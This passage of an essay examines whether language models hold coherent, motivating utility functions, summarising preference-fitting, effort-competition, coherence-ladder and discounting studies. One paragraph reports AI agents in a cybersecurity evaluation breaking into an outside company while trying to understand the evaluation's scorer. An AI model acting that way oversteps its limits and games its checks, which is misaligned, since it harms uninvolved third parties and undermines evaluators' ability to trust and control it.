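The probability of choosing outcome 1 is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If a parrot has an average utility of 1.5, a goldfish has 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 1, so the language model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted these utilities better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical tools could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity.

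These findings make the behavioural description more informative than Shah's construction, because the utilities predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them. But the method only allows the answers "A" and "B", with no option for "no preference", so it has trouble detecting the gaps that Thornley describes. The choices are also about imaginary outcomes, so they may not show what a model would act to bring about, just as an employee might have clear views on which charities are best but not work harder when the company promises to donate to one of them.

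### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, using outcomes about saving people or animals and outcomes about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

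They then told the models to enter a competition with an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low, and a panel of three other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome each was for.

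| Comparison | How often the former won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since telling them to try harder improved their work. A larger difference in utility didn't help, and neither did time to reason in the essay task. An offer to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

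This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the fitted utilities to be the models' goals. An explicit maximiser with those utilities would write as well as it could whenever winning led to something it valued. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then it's odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse. Perhaps post-training had taught them to avoid helping with anything that looks harmful, which would affect their writing without any calculation about consequences.

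Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and all their tasks involved writing. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found a closer connection between preferences and some other behaviour. Models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A preference can therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

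### Preferences that break down when the options change

Another study from June 2026 questions whether the preferences are coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from *Utility Engineering* and made each one gradually better or worse, producing 100 "ladders" of seven versions each. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers saving ten pandas to getting a parrot, for instance, should be no less likely to choose the pandas when there are twenty.

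For each ladder and comparison statement, the researchers checked whether the model's chance of choosing the ladder statement ever fell as the statement improved. It never fell in 59.5% of cases on average, and individual models ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models usually knew which version was better, since they picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did better than the largest, and letting the models reason raised the score of all three sizes. (It lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.)

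This test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. Most of the failures were probably small, since on average a curve that never fell fitted the results very closely. However, a model that didn't respond to the improvements at all would also pass, because its curve would be flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, so part of its apparent coherence may come from responding little to the changes.

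The results are therefore compatible with a rough ranking that breaks down in its details. They rule out that the models exactly maximise a single stable utility function over these statements, but no practical agent would maximise exactly. They also cast doubt on Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that size alone brings models closer to doing so.

None of these models was designed as an explicit maximiser. A model might still calculate expected utilities somewhere in its layers, and the fact that researchers can read utilities from its internal activity is some evidence that it has what it needs to do so. But this information can be present without guiding what the model does, and the competition experiment suggests that it usually doesn't guide the model's choices in ordinary writing tasks.

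A system can also pursue an objective relentlessly without having stable preferences about unrelated things, such as parrots and pandas. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This looks much more like Byrnes's consequentialism than imitation of a conscientious employee. But the agents were searching for a way to reach a goal within one task, which is different from having a fixed utility function that governs everything an agent does for decades.

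The water company's owners could try to approximate that function by instructing a language model to deliver as much clean drinking water as possible. They wouldn't have to define water in code, because the model has learned the concept from text. This removes much of the difficulty Millidge describes in writing a utility oracle. However, the model would follow the instruction because of its training, and might weigh it against other things it had learned to do. If the owners added a powerful planner to search for plans the model rated highly, the planner could exploit errors in the model's concept of clean water, as it could with any learned utility function.

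### What language models take from human brains

A language model runs on ordinary chips and has no living body, and nobody gives it hunger or a fear of death. It learns only partly as an animal does. Brains probably also learn by predicting what they will sense next, but Byrnes points out that a brain can't turn its predictions of other people directly into actions. For example, hearing someone speak lets you predict sounds, but to speak yourself you have to send commands to your own larynx. A pretrained model can act on its predictions directly, because predicting a word and writing it are almost the same operation.

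People also imitate selectively. You may be more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model doesn't need admiration or any other motive to imitate, because its training produces imitation.

However, Byrnes thinks models that learn human behaviour also acquire human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these produced the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found a possible example when they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in humans. Its simplest form divides the value of a reward $n$ months away by $1 + kn$, where $k$ measures impatience.

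Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the choice is between $1,000 now and $1,150 in two months. The later sum is worth 1,150/1.2 = $958, so the agent takes the $1,000. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth 1,000/2.2 = $455 and 1,150/2.4 = $479, so the agent prefers the larger one. When the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. An agent that discounted by the same percentage every month would never reverse its choice like this.

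Larger models' choices fitted the hyperbolic curve better, although the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. If the finding holds, the more capable models discounted more like humans and less like an ideal maximiser. They most likely learned to do this from human text, since a machine has no other obvious reason to discount this way.

In a test by Ajayi and colleagues, models answering without reasoning passed 68% of the time for statements about lives and species, but only about 40% of the time for statements about religion and personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in what people have written about these subjects.

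The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would learn much as a brain does but could have motives no human has. A language model is almost the reverse, since it learns in a way no human could yet picks up many human habits. It would be able to calm an angry creditor without ever having feared bankruptcy, because it has learned from people who did fear it.

Training a model on human text is a practical way to build a capable agent without giving it drives or a body, since the text already exists. Its success is much weaker evidence that such abilities could arise without drives or bodies anywhere in their history. Humans, who have both, spent thousands of years working out how to trade, argue and build, and the model learned from the results.
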